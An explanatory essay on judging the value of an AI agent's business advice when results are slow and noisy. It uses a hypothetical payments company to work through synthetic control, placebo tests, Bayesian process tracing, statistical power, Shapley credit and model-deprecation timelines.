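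Forecasters can also predict the result of each option under each combination of hidden causes. The company would ask for expected profit with and without the split, and the answers would be 95 and 100 in a strong market and 55 and 60 in a weak one. Weighting these by the chance of each market gives 75 with the split and 80 without it. This method fails if the company leaves out an important cause, and the number of questions grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no causes and two options require 2,048 forecasts, far more than a prediction market could attract traders for.

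### Recent use in markets and language models

Most decision markets are in cryptocurrency. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, an October 2026 report by the investment firm Galaxy, counts $50.5 million under the control of these markets across 22 DAOs, which are organisations whose members usually vote with digital tokens. That shows people are willing to use the markets, but not that the markets lead to good decisions. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to make a proposal's price look good without creating matching value for token holders, and concludes that these systems still need human reviewers. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) adds that a handful of people may decide how a market is set up, even if the members vote to use it.

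Manifold's users also tried a decision market at rock-paper-scissors. Their opponent committed to a move before each round's betting, and the users then played the move with the highest price. The users won 4–3, but someone playing at random would win such a match half the time, and Manifold's newsletter doesn't treat it as a serious test. The newsletter also raises the more practical problem that traders can earn interest elsewhere. A contract that takes two years to pay out, and may only return the buyer's money, has to be badly mispriced before correcting it is worthwhile.

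Language models remove some of these costs because they can answer 2,048 questions without tying up any money. *PROPHET* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, uses a model to estimate how much a news event influences the answer to a question. The model estimates the probability of "yes" given the event and a set of related events, and separately estimates the probability of those related events. The strong-and-weak-market calculation uses the same inputs. The payments company could do this in an afternoon with several models. It should ask them to list possible hidden causes before giving any numbers, and have the head of engineering add those that only an insider would know, such as the customer who is about to leave.

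## Judging a single past decision that has no comparison group

Suppose the payments company went ahead with the split. Two years later, the finance director checks the record and finds that an average change to the software takes €3,000 of engineers' time, down from €4,000 (all the company's figures are illustrative). The head of engineering credits the split, but AI coding tools also improved in those two years, and several engineers left. The forecasts the company wrote down before choosing show what the agent expected, but not why costs fell.

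### A comparison built from several companies

No single competitor may resemble the payments company closely, but a mixture of several might. This is the idea behind synthetic control, a method economists use when one country, state or company changes course and a few others do not. As Abadie (2021) explains in *Using Synthetic Controls*, the analyst gives each unaffected company $j$, called a donor, a weight $w_j$. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The estimated cost without the split at time $t$ is then

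$$\hat Y_t(0)=\sum_j w_j Y_{jt},$$

where $Y_{jt}$ is donor $j$'s cost. The analyst chooses the weights that make the mixture most like the payments company before the split, ignoring everything that happened afterwards.

| Company that kept one program | Weight | Cost of a change before | Cost two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | €4,200 | €3,600 |
| B | 0.3 | €3,600 | €3,200 |
| C | 0.2 | €4,100 | €3,700 |
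| Weighted mixture | 1.0 | €4,000 | €3,500 |

The mixture's costs fell by €500 without a split. If the mixture is a good stand-in for the company, the split caused at most the other €500 of the company's €1,000 saving.

Abadie's running example is German reunification in 1990. The mix of countries that best matched West Germany was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. In the 1980s, its output per person averaged $15,802, against $15,809 for West Germany and $13,669 for a plain average of the 16 donor countries. Readers can see the weights and dispute them. For example, if reunification also drew investment away from Austria, the mix would have grown more slowly as a result, and the method would understate the harm to West Germany.

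A close match before the decision is the main reason to trust the estimate, but it can be a coincidence. A coincidence is more likely when the records are short, the costs fluctuate a lot and there are many donors to choose from. The company can test for this by fitting the weights on the earlier half of the pre-split data and checking whether the mixture still tracks the company in the later half. If it doesn't, the company should drop the method. Abadie also points out that analysts can publish the weights before the decision takes effect. The payments company could have put them in its record, so that nobody could later pick the competitors that made the split look best.

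### Placebo tests and their smallest p-value

Even a good mixture will drift away from the company by chance. To judge whether €500 is unusual, the analyst pretends that each donor in turn made the split, builds a mixture for it from the other companies, and calculates

$$r_j=\frac{\text{typical error of the mixture after the split date}}{\text{typical error before it}}.$$

If the split mattered, the payments company's ratio should be among the largest. With $J$ donors, the p-value is the share of all $J+1$ companies, including the payments company, whose ratio is at least as large as the payments company's.

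With 19 donors, the smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/20=0.05$, which requires the company to have the largest ratio of all 20. If one donor has a larger ratio, the p-value is 0.10. With three donors, the p-value cannot be below 0.25, however much the company saved.

*Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) offers a partial remedy. Its test leaves out two units at a time, which produces many more comparisons and a finer scale of p-values. For California's 1988 tobacco law, using data on 39 states, the ordinary placebo test gave a p-value of 0.026, the lowest it can give with that many states, and the refined test gave 0.024.

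Both tests assume that every unit was equally likely to be the one that changed. Lei and Sudijono calculate that the California result could lose significance at the 0.05 level if some states' chances were about 1.4 times higher or lower than an equal share. They consider the result robust to moderate differences in those chances. The same margin looks too small for companies, because a company whose engineers constantly block each other's work could easily be several times as likely to split its program as one with tidy code. Abadie accepts that random assignment is improbable in such cases and that a placebo can be hard to define, as with German reunification, since France had no other country to reunify with. It is safest to read the p-value as a ranking of how unusual the company's result is among its peers.

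### When no credible donors exist

The payments company would probably never get as far as a placebo test. Its competitors may all have split their programs already, or may refuse to share their costs. Those that do share them may count changes differently.

A weighted average of the donors also can't fall outside their range, so if changes cost €4,000 at the payments company and less than €3,500 at every donor, no set of weights will match it. Comparing growth rates instead of levels sometimes helps but usually adds noise. And if costs normally swing by €600 from year to year for reasons specific to each company, a €500 effect will be very hard to detect.

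Better AI coding tools are a particular problem because the payments company may have adopted them faster than its donors did. A change that affects every company equally cancels out of the comparison, but faster adoption would make savings from the tools look like savings from the split. If the company can't find donors with similar programs and similar use of AI, it should not use synthetic control.

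### Looking for traces inside the company

Without donors, the company can still examine its own history. Process tracing, a method from political science, asks what a cause would have left behind if it had really produced the result, then checks for those traces. Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, compares it to detective work and shows how Bayes' rule can express it. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

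$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)+P(\text{not }H)\,P(E\mid\text{not }H)}.$$

Let the claim be that the split caused most of the saving by freeing teams from waiting for one another. The assessors give it a prior probability of 0.4, because AI tools are a strong rival explanation. They then find that each part of the program became cheaper to change soon after engineers separated it. They judge that this pattern would appear with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, so the claim rises to

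$$\frac{0.4\times0.6}{0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.1}=0.8.$$

If teams really stopped waiting for one another, the release calendar should show them releasing updates separately. The assessors expect that with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. The calendar shows that all the teams still release together every second Thursday. The probability of *not* seeing separate releases is 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, so the claim falls to

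$$\frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.5}\approx0.29.$$

| Trace | Probability beforehand | If found | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part became cheaper soon after its separation | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Teams release separately | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

Finding separate releases would have given the claim little support, because teams might release separately even if it were false. Their absence counts strongly against the claim, because it could hardly be true without them. Bennett calls this check a hoop test, because an explanation has to jump through the hoop to remain plausible. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false.

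The figure of 0.29 applies only to the explanation about waiting. The split may have saved money another way, for instance because engineers can test a small program faster than a large one, but that would be a separate claim with its own traces.

### Ruling out other causes

So far, the calculation has put every other explanation under "false". The assessors need to spell them out, and Bennett gives a standard list to start from, including outside events, changes in measurement, people dropping out and programmes that tackle the easiest cases first. Applied to the payments company, it suggests searches like these:

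| Rival cause | What the company should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| AI coding tools improved | Costs fell when engineers got the new tools, even in parts nobody had separated yet |
| Engineers began to record smaller changes | The number of changes rose as the cost of each fell |
| The team separated the easiest parts first | Savings shrank as the work reached harder parts |
| The slowest engineers left | Costs barely moved for those who stayed |

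Bennett warns against investigating the favoured explanation in depth and the others only briefly. Evidence that fits one explanation can still count against it if it fits another better. Suppose the assessors give the split a probability of 0.4 and better tools, the only other possible cause, 0.6. The number of releases has risen, which they would expect with probability 0.7 after a successful split and 0.9 with better tools. The rise therefore lowers the probability of the split explanation from 0.40 to 0.34.

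Ruling out rival explanations supports the claim only if the list of explanations is complete, and no one can be sure that it is. The formula also works only if the explanations are mutually exclusive. If the split and the tools could have acted together, the assessors need to list four explanations: the split alone, the tools alone, both, and neither. Evidence that distinguishes "both" from "the split alone" is usually hard to find.

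In contribution analysis, the evaluator expects that several causes acted together. The evaluator writes out the steps by which a programme should have led to the result, gathers evidence on each step and on outside influences, and judges whether the programme played a real part. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne add the tests of process tracing to this framework, using the example of a teaching programme meant to improve girls' school results. They aim to increase confidence that a programme had an effect, without measuring its size.

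The traces may not show how large the saving was, which the finance director needs to know. A saving of €50 per change and one of €500 could leave much the same traces, but only the larger one might repay a year of engineering work. A long chain of steps also needs strong evidence for each step. If the company is 90% sure of each of four independent steps, it should be only 66% sure of the whole chain.

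### A World Bank report and a country's reforms

*Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo, 2025) describes a real use of this approach to evaluate advice with incomplete evidence. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group examined whether one of the Bank's reports had influenced reforms in an unnamed middle-income country.

The evaluators "needed to find" some overlap between the report and the reforms, because finding none would have been strong evidence that the report had no influence. They would "love to find" the report's particular wording in the reform document, provided nobody else had proposed anything similar.

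Early evidence suggested that a think tank in the country, which had reached similar conclusions, had influenced the reforms more than the Bank had. The evaluators then compared successive drafts to see when each idea first appeared. Many ideas were missing from the think tank's early documents but appeared in early drafts of the Bank's report and then in the think tank's later report. Bank staff had been meeting regularly with the think tank. The evaluators concluded that the Bank had influenced the reforms partly through the think tank.

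They also found an official speech in which the head of state cited the Bank to justify a change of direction. They had not expected such an acknowledgement in a country sensitive to outside interference, so they treated it as strong evidence. They concluded that the Bank's work "very probably" contributed as they had described, which means about 80% on their scale. They advise against printing such numbers in final reports unless someone can quantify the likelihoods meaningfully.

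The comparison of drafts is persuasive, but the evaluators never managed to interview the national officials, and the think tank sent only a short, mostly vague statement. If the think tank's staff had suggested the ideas to the Bank in conversation, the drafts could look the same. Most of the detailed testimony came from Bank employees. The evaluators also work for the Bank, and they picked the case because it looked like a success. Even if their verdict is right, it covers only whether the advice had influence, not whether it was good.

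### Whether one case can be enough

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that evidence from within a case can establish what caused its outcome, without a comparison group. Juries convict people without examining an otherwise identical case in which the defendant acted differently. Investigators blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on a failed seal in one of its rockets, and NASA redesigned the rockets before flying again.

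Cartwright suggests that investigators rule out rival explanations and also check whether the effect had the expected timing and size, whether the cause had the conditions it needed, whether the steps between cause and effect took place, and whether the cause left side effects. Suppose someone swallows poison, quickly takes a drug that induces vomiting, and survives. Finding most of the poison in the vomit is good evidence that the drug saved them, even without an untreated patient for comparison.

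Cartwright supports this with the same kind of equation that statisticians use to justify randomised trials. For case $i$,

$$O_i=\alpha_iT_i+W_i,$$

where $O_i$ is the outcome, $T_i$ the treatment, $\alpha_i$ the difference the treatment makes in that case and $W_i$ the effect of everything else. A trial estimates the average of $\alpha_i$. It can show that a treatment worked for some participants, but not for which ones. A case study investigates $\alpha_i$ for one participant by checking the conditions it depends on.

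This is a good argument that a single case can be evidence of causation, but its usefulness depends on how much people already know about the causes involved. The Challenger investigators could draw on physics and on tests of the materials. Cartwright agrees that case studies need this kind of general knowledge. People know much less about what makes software easy to change.

Finding the cause of a result also differs from judging the decision. Suppose the company establishes that the split made changes cheaper, but repairing the old program would have made them just as cheap. The split still caused the saving, but choosing it over the repair gained nothing. The traces show what happened after the split, $Y(1)$. For $Y(0)$, the result of keeping and repairing the program, the company still has only the agent's forecast of €7.1 million and the panel's lower estimates.

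### Invented numbers and interested witnesses

Critics of explicit probabilities object that people make up the likelihoods. In the payments example, if the assessors had given separate releases a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.95, the claim's final probability would have been 0.55 instead of 0.29. Few people could defend choosing 0.95 over 0.85, or the reverse, yet that choice decides whether the claim looks more likely than not.

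*Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) defends the approach against such doubts. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) makes the more modest case that writing the numbers down shows where people disagree. If the finance director says 0.95 and the outside engineer says 0.85, they know exactly what to discuss. Bennett recommends formal calculation for only the few most important pieces of evidence, and suggests trying different priors or asking several people for their estimates. The company could report a range, here 0.29 to 0.55, and admit that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

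Assessors can also choose evidence to suit the answer. To guard against this and hindsight bias, they should write down the traces and likelihoods before they open the logs. Some selection happens before the assessment begins, because organisations keep only some documents. If the company saved its steering committee's minutes but deleted the engineers' chat messages, the surviving files will mostly contain the managers' view.

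Witnesses may have something to gain. The head of engineering commissioned the split, and would call it a success with a probability of perhaps 0.95 if it worked and 0.8 if it didn't. That testimony therefore raises the probability that the split worked only from 0.40 to 0.44. An admission that the split had disappointed would be far more informative.

Evaluators can easily overcount agreement among witnesses. Suppose three engineers each say that the split helped, and each statement is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability of the claim rises from 0.40 to 0.95 if the engineers reached their views separately, but only to 0.67 if they settled on a shared story, because their statements then count as one. Beach and Raimondo advise treating sources as independent only when evaluators can show that they are.

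### What an AI agent's records can add

An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than a human adviser. Stored logs may include every file it opened, every calculation it ran and the time of each step. The assessors could use them to check whether the agent examined repairing the old program, or wrote its recommendation before looking for support. If agents also did some of the coding, the assessors could use those logs to check whether costs fell when a part of the program became separate or when the company switched to a newer model.

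*Insights Generator* (2026) shows how other AI systems might search such records. An investigating agent receives one hypothesis about how other agents behave and must judge it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Each piece of evidence needs a word-for-word quotation and a reference to its log, so a person can look it up. The agent's instructions also forbid generalising from fewer than 20 logs in a comparison. Thousands of coding sessions would easily meet that minimum, but the original recommendation to split the program came from a single piece of work, so its log can't show a pattern.

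The agent's stated reasons are useful mainly because it gave them before anyone knew the result. It predicted that "teams will release updates without waiting for each other", which the company could check, and the release calendar showed it was wrong. If the agent explains the decision two years later, the explanation is much weaker evidence. A capable language model can write a convincing account of why the split succeeded whether or not it did, so the account has a likelihood ratio close to one and should barely change anyone's mind.

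Even if the agent is trying to be honest, its explanation may leave out whatever actually produced the recommendation. The assessors therefore also need records that the agent did not write and could not edit, such as invoices, the release calendar and logs saved automatically by a separate system. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for these records because it may accept the same mistaken explanation.

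### Language models as investigators

The closest tests of language models in this role concern root-cause analysis, or finding the fault behind a system failure. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), models read reports of failures in cloud services and had to name the cause. They often left out critical technical details or invented plausible causes. In one case, users could not upload files because of a changed setting in the system that distributes traffic between servers. The model correctly described the upload problem but blamed an unspecified "backend service, API, or database" issue.

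It still received high marks, because the automatic scoring gave credit for words its answer shared with the correct one. A hurried human reader could make a similar mistake. An account of the payments company that correctly describes cheaper changes, busier teams and a new design may sound well informed even if it gets the cause wrong.

The models in that benchmark had little evidence beyond the reports. Giving a model more freedom to investigate may help, since *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that simple set-ups diagnosed failures better than agents with hand-crafted procedures. But *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) documents faults in the reasoning of agents diagnosing cloud failures.

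*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for heavy-vehicle software that gives several AI analysts the same neutral description of a failure and has them work in separate sessions. One reconstructs the timeline, another looks for alternative explanations, and a third traces the behaviour through the code. A fourth looks for a recent change that could have caused the failure, and abstains if it finds no evidence of one. If the person who reported the failure already suspected a cause, a separate analyst evaluates that suspicion. The payments company could likewise withhold the head of engineering's opinion from most of its analysts.

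Success at root-cause analysis would be only partial evidence that a model can judge the split. Engineers can often confirm a technical fault by reversing the change and seeing whether the failure stops, but nobody can rerun two years of a company's history. Randomised trials could provide a better test. Researchers could give a model the files of businesses that received some advice, ask how much the advice changed each one's profits, and compare the model's average answer with the effect the trial measured. The model would fail if its average was far off, but even with an accurate average it could be wrong about every business, because its errors might cancel out.

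## Measuring and crediting effects spread across many places

The finance director has so far judged the split only by what a change to the software costs. But the split may also mean that support staff get fewer complaints about failed payments and salespeople can promise new features sooner. Suppose the payments company has 40 teams, most of them outside engineering, and each produces work worth €1 million a year (all the company's figures are illustrative). If the split makes every team 1% more productive, the company gains €400,000 a year, but probably none of the team leaders will notice.

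Each team's output also varies from year to year for many other reasons. Suppose its standard deviation around the forecast is 10%. A 1% gain then raises a team's chance of beating its forecast from 50% to 54%. About 22 of the 40 teams would beat it, compared with 20 if the split did nothing.

Averaging over all the teams helps, but not enough. If their results vary independently, the standard error of the average is

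$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}=\frac{10}{\sqrt{40}}\approx1.6\text{ points},$$

which is larger than the gain itself. The company has only about a 10% chance of getting a statistically significant result. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which they call 80% power. At the 5% significance level, that takes

$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2.8\times10}{1}\right)^2=784\text{ teams},$$

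where $\delta$ is the gain. The 2.8 is the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance plus 0.84 more, so that four estimates in five clear the bar. Even this assumes that the forecasts are right on average about what the teams would have produced anyway. If the company had to estimate that from a comparison group, it would need 1,568 teams in each group.

### When every team has the same bad year

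The calculation also assumes that one team's luck is unrelated to another's. But a weak Christmas for shops would hurt sales, support and engineering at once. If the results of any two teams correlate at $\rho$, the standard error becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard error for 40 teams from 1.6 points to 3.5, and with ten thousand teams it would still be 3.2. If the correlation is above about 0.0013, no number of teams is enough to reach 80% power.

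A randomised comparison group would cancel out shocks that hit everyone, but the payments company can't create one because all 40 teams depend on the same software.

### What advertisers can't see in millions of customers

Advertisers have the same problem, even with far more data. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomised experiments covering $2.8 million of online adverts for large American retailers and financial firms. In a typical retail campaign, the adverts cost $0.14 per person, and people spent an average of $7 at the retailer, with a standard deviation of $75. To earn a 25% return, the adverts had to raise spending by $0.35 per person, which is a 5% increase in sales but less than 0.5% of the standard deviation.

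An experiment on two million people, half of whom see the adverts, would usually detect that such a campaign had some effect. An experiment on 200,000 people would miss the effect 74% of the time. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably tell a 50% return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return is over 100 percentage points wide. A campaign that appeared to earn 20% might have lost 30% or earned 70%. Lewis and Rao caution that small firms and new products may be easier to study.

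Better statistics only partly solve the problem. If past sales explain half the variation between customers, adjusting for them improves the estimate as much as doubling the sample. For the payments company, that would cut the requirement from 784 teams to 392, still about ten times as many as it has. Measuring for longer can also help, but Lewis and Rao show that an extra week improves the estimate only if that week's effect is more than about half the average so far. The effects of adverts often fade too quickly for this. A software split could keep saving money for years, so a longer record should be more useful there, provided that the random variation is independent from year to year.

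Comparisons without randomisation are riskier still, because a small bias can swamp a small effect. An advert that costs half a cent and earns $30 per extra sale breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. Suppose 5% of people would have bought anyway, but the advertiser targets people who are a tenth more likely to buy, at 5.5%. That difference is 30 times the effect the advert needs to break even. (Lewis and Rao give a ratio of 600, but that requires a difference of 10 percentage points.) The payments company would have the same problem if it compared teams that were eager to use the new services with teams that weren't.

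The choice of outcome also affects whether a small effect can be detected. One experiment in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* covered 13.7 million consumers, and AI wrote some of the marketing messages that the treated half received. Sales rose by an estimated 1.6%, but the standard error was twice that. With that much noise, the experiment would have needed about 440 million people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It did detect a 3% rise in the share of people who bought something, because that share is less noisy than total spending.

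### Choosing what to add up

The payments company could measure all the effects together using one total, such as its profit. This total includes small effects nobody thought to look for, but it also includes every unrelated change in the business and doesn't show whether any teams lost out.

It could instead add up effects that it measured separately. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes this as standard practice for online experiments and a reasonable approximation when effects are small. The online retailer's researchers did this for four uses of AI and got about $5 per consumer a year. But fewer than 1% of consumers took part in more than one experiment, so nobody knows how the uses interact. Better search results might leave shoppers with fewer questions for the chatbot. The researchers also summed only the uses with positive estimates, which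 left out AI-written titles for Google adverts, with an estimated effect of −4.5%. That estimate could easily be due to chance, but so could the 1.6% for marketing messages, which they included.

Counting only the good results biases a total upwards, a problem known as the winner's curse. Suppose a manager at the payments company collects success stories from teams that beat their forecast by more than 10%. If the split helped every team by 1%, the manager should find about seven such teams, with an average gain of 15.5%. If it did nothing, the manager should still find about six, with an average gain of 15.3%.

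*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* shows that this bias shrinks when each experiment has more people in it, but not when there are more experiments, so collecting more stories doesn't remove it. The paper proposes using one part of the data to pick the winners and another to measure their effects. *Breaking the Winner's Curse* instead lowers the estimates to offset the exaggeration.

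The company could also measure only the few places where the effect is probably large. If ten teams gained 4% each and the other 30 gained nothing, the total gain would still be €400,000, but a test on those ten would be twice as sensitive as a test for a 1% gain across all 40. The company has to name the ten teams in advance, and it will miss any effect on the other 30. If those 30 each lost 1%, the true gain would be €100,000 rather than €400,000.

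The company could also model each step from the decision to its effect. If the split saves each of its 60 engineers two hours of waiting a week, for 46 weeks at €60 an hour, it saves about €330,000 a year. Each figure is easier to measure than the company's profit, but the errors compound. If three of the figures each have a standard error of 30%, the result has one of about 54%. A step in the model may also be completely wrong. Engineers who no longer wait for one another may wait for the security team instead, in which case the split saves no time.

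Chains can understate effects too. In *Mapping AI into Production*, the startups that received information about AI earned 1.9 times the comparison group's revenue but completed only 12% more tasks. Anyone who had valued the information by counting tasks would probably have greatly underestimated it.

### Losses that fall on other people

All of these methods can miss harm that doesn't appear in the buyer's accounts. Suppose the new services sometimes decline a valid card, and 20,000 shops each lose one €30 sale over two years. The shops lose €600,000 in sales, although some of those customers may spend the money at another shop. The payments company, which charges a 1% fee, loses €6,000 in fees.

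No shop would notice one missing sale, and the finance director would have no reason to look into €6,000. The company has to look for this kind of harm actively, for instance by counting declined cards that worked elsewhere within the hour, or by phoning a random sample of shops. The record it makes before the work starts should also name the people who might lose out.

### Dividing the credit

Even if the company knew the total effect, people would disagree about who deserved credit. The agent recommended the split, the engineers carried it out, and some of the result was luck. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result. His method gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could have joined.

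Let $v$ be the saving over two years compared with leaving the program alone:

| Who contributes | Saving | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | Zero by definition, but nobody observed what leaving the program alone would have cost |
| Agent's plan, carried out by contractors | €100,000 | Never happened |
| Engineers, without the agent's advice | €300,000 | Never happened |
| Agent's plan, carried out by the engineers | €800,000 | Happened, but the saving is an estimate |

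If the engineers come first, the agent adds €500,000. If the agent comes first, it adds €100,000. The agent's Shapley value is therefore

$$\tfrac12\big[v(\text{agent})-v(\text{neither})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{engineers})\big]=€300{,}000,$$

and the engineers' is €500,000. The two shares add up to the whole saving, which is one of the method's attractions.

The division depends on two events that never happened, so it is less exact than it looks. If the engineers would have saved €700,000 without advice, perhaps because they had been planning a similar split for years, the agent's share drops to €100,000, even though the company's accounts would be the same. If a contract paid the agent's supplier by results, the company and the supplier would have good reason to argue about the agent's share.

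Luck makes credit for the saving harder to divide. Suppose €200,000 of the saving came from a price cut by the hosting provider that helped only the new design. The company could subtract that amount and divide the remaining €600,000, which gives the agent €200,000 and the engineers €400,000. But the price cut wasn't luck if the agent's report had predicted it. The company could instead treat luck as a third party, but it would then need eight values rather than four.

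The online retailer is a rare case in which researchers have measured nearly all the figures needed to calculate Shapley values. The retailer compared several ways of answering shoppers' questions before they buy. An AI chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service, and a chatbot that passed some questions to people raised them by 25%. Shoppers with the combined service spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, which implies that people alone would have raised sales by about 12.1%. The Shapley values are therefore 14.6 percentage points for the AI and 10.4 for the people.

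The separate effects of AI and people add up to 28.4%, more than the 25% they achieved together, so they seem to have partly replaced each other. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* instead interprets the 25% as a sign that they strongly complement each other. The estimates are too uncertain to settle this, since the 11.5% is significant only at the 10% level. The retailer could make these comparisons because it had thousands of shoppers to assign to different services.

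To judge whether advice was worth its price, a buyer needs to know how much the advice added, not its Shapley value. If a consultancy had charged €400,000 for the same plan, the company would have been right to pay, because the plan added €500,000 to what the engineers would have saved alone. If the company had compared the price with the Shapley value of €300,000, it would have wrongly concluded that the plan was too expensive.

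### Consultants in Indian textile plants

A randomised trial can estimate that added value directly. In *Does Management Matter*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms. The practices these plants adopted raised productivity by 17% in the first year by improving quality and efficiency and reducing inventories. If plants varied as much as the payments company's teams, comparing six plants with six others would be enough to detect an effect that large, but the split's effect on each team is tiny.

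Within three years, the firms that received consulting had opened more plants, a benefit that first-year productivity figures would not include. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last*, found that nine years after the trial the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more practices than the comparison plants. Many practices had also spread to other plants within the same firms, so counting only the plants that received the advice would understate its reach.

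The most common explanations for dropping practices included managers leaving and directors having too little time. The same advice was therefore worth more where the right people stayed, which makes it hard to split the credit between an adviser and a manager. The trial shows that good advice can have large, lasting effects, but Lewis and Rao note that even its researchers struggled to state a precise financial return.

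### How much profit companies credit to AI

Most recent estimates of what AI does for company profits come from asking executives. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 80% of those who use AI at work thought it had made them more productive. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, and about 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to it and called its impact significant. Many of those who saw no effect on overall profit still reported financial gains in particular departments.

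People may overrate their own gains, the time they save may never turn into profit, or profits may have risen by too little for anyone to see. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. In *Firm Data on AI*, a survey by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. That result means little for the same reason, since an executive whose company gained 1% would probably give the same answer as one whose company gained nothing.

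Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, estimated AI's effect on output per worker in two ways from a survey of nearly 750 financial executives. Asked directly, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% on average in 2025. Their separate answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment implied a rise of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects better quality and revenue that has yet to arrive. They point out that, in each sector, the gain executives reported for 2025 roughly matches the gain implied by their forecasts for 2026. But because the 2026 figures are forecasts, the match shows only that the executives expect the revenue to come.

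The answers were also coarse. The smallest increase executives could report was "1 to 5%", which the researchers counted as 3%. The gap between the two measures remained when they used the ends of each range instead, but ranges this wide provide little information about an effect near 1%.

Baslandze and colleagues asked executives specifically about changes due to AI, which they consider an advantage because ordinary accounts mix those changes with everything else. But this separation relies on each executive's guess about what revenue would have been without AI.

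## Track records, payment and trust while results are pending

A buyer who can't measure what an AI agent contributed to one result might judge it by its record over many decisions, where luck should even out, but slow results delay that record. Suppose the payments company asks its agent for advice on ten large decisions a quarter, such as which supplier to use or which country to enter, and each takes two years to show its result (these figures are again illustrative). By the time the first result arrives, the company will have made 80 decisions on the advice of an agent with no record.

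The record then grows slowly. Suppose the company can score each decision as a success or a failure, and the agent's advice succeeds 60% of the time while managers deciding alone succeed 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company needs

$$n=\frac{2.8^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5)}{0.1^2}\approx385$$

decisions from each. At ten a quarter, that takes nearly ten years, plus two more for the last results. If the company already knew its managers' success rate, it would need about 194 decisions from the agent, which is still almost five years' worth.

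Scoring the forecasts in each report would be faster, because some of them come due within months. Twenty dated forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.2 give about as much information as four independent ones. But good forecasts don't show that the agent recommended the better option.

### Models that retire before their results arrive

Few models stay in use long enough to build even a short record. OpenAI released its 2026 flagship models 7 to 11 weeks apart, from GPT-5.4 in March to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to endoflife.date, which tracks how long software remains available. A company that always switched to the newest model would have used each for about nine weeks, long enough for seven decisions. At that pace, about eleven newer models will have appeared by the time the result of the first decision is known.

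Developers also withdraw old models. These dates come from endoflife.date and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*:

| Model | Released | Shutdown | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 32 |

GPT-4o is the exception. The result of a decision made with it in its first month would have arrived before the shutdown, but any buyer still using it by then would have passed up better models for two years.

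The old record's usefulness depends on how much models change. Suppose each model's success rate on the company's decisions differs from its predecessor's by a random amount, typically 3 percentage points. Over eleven models, those changes add up to about $3\sqrt{11}\approx10$ points. Even if the company knew the oldest model's success rate exactly, that would be no more informative about the newest model than 25 of the newest model's own results.

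If the agent did well because the company gave it good data and had an engineer challenge every draft, a new model will probably benefit from both. It will probably also make the mistakes that most models share.

The company can test for carry-over directly. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and the new model before switching. To compare decisions, the company could give the new model the files from old cases and see whether it makes the same recommendations as the old one. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, their success rates on those cases can't differ by more than 10 percentage points, because only different advice can lead to different results. A small sample makes this limit less certain. If the models agree on 36 of 40 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be between about 3% and 24%.

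As in any test on finished projects, the new model must not have learned the results in training. Comparing both models on new decisions avoids that risk, but the old model may be retired too soon. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, enough for about seven decisions. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, although it announced GPT-4o's shutdown only three months ahead.

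### What people learn when feedback is late

The company might trust an experienced manager's feeling for which advice is sound. Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists known for opposite views of expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that such feelings deserve trust only if the environment contains cues that reliably predict later events and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Stock pickers lack reliable cues because the price already reflects any useful public information.

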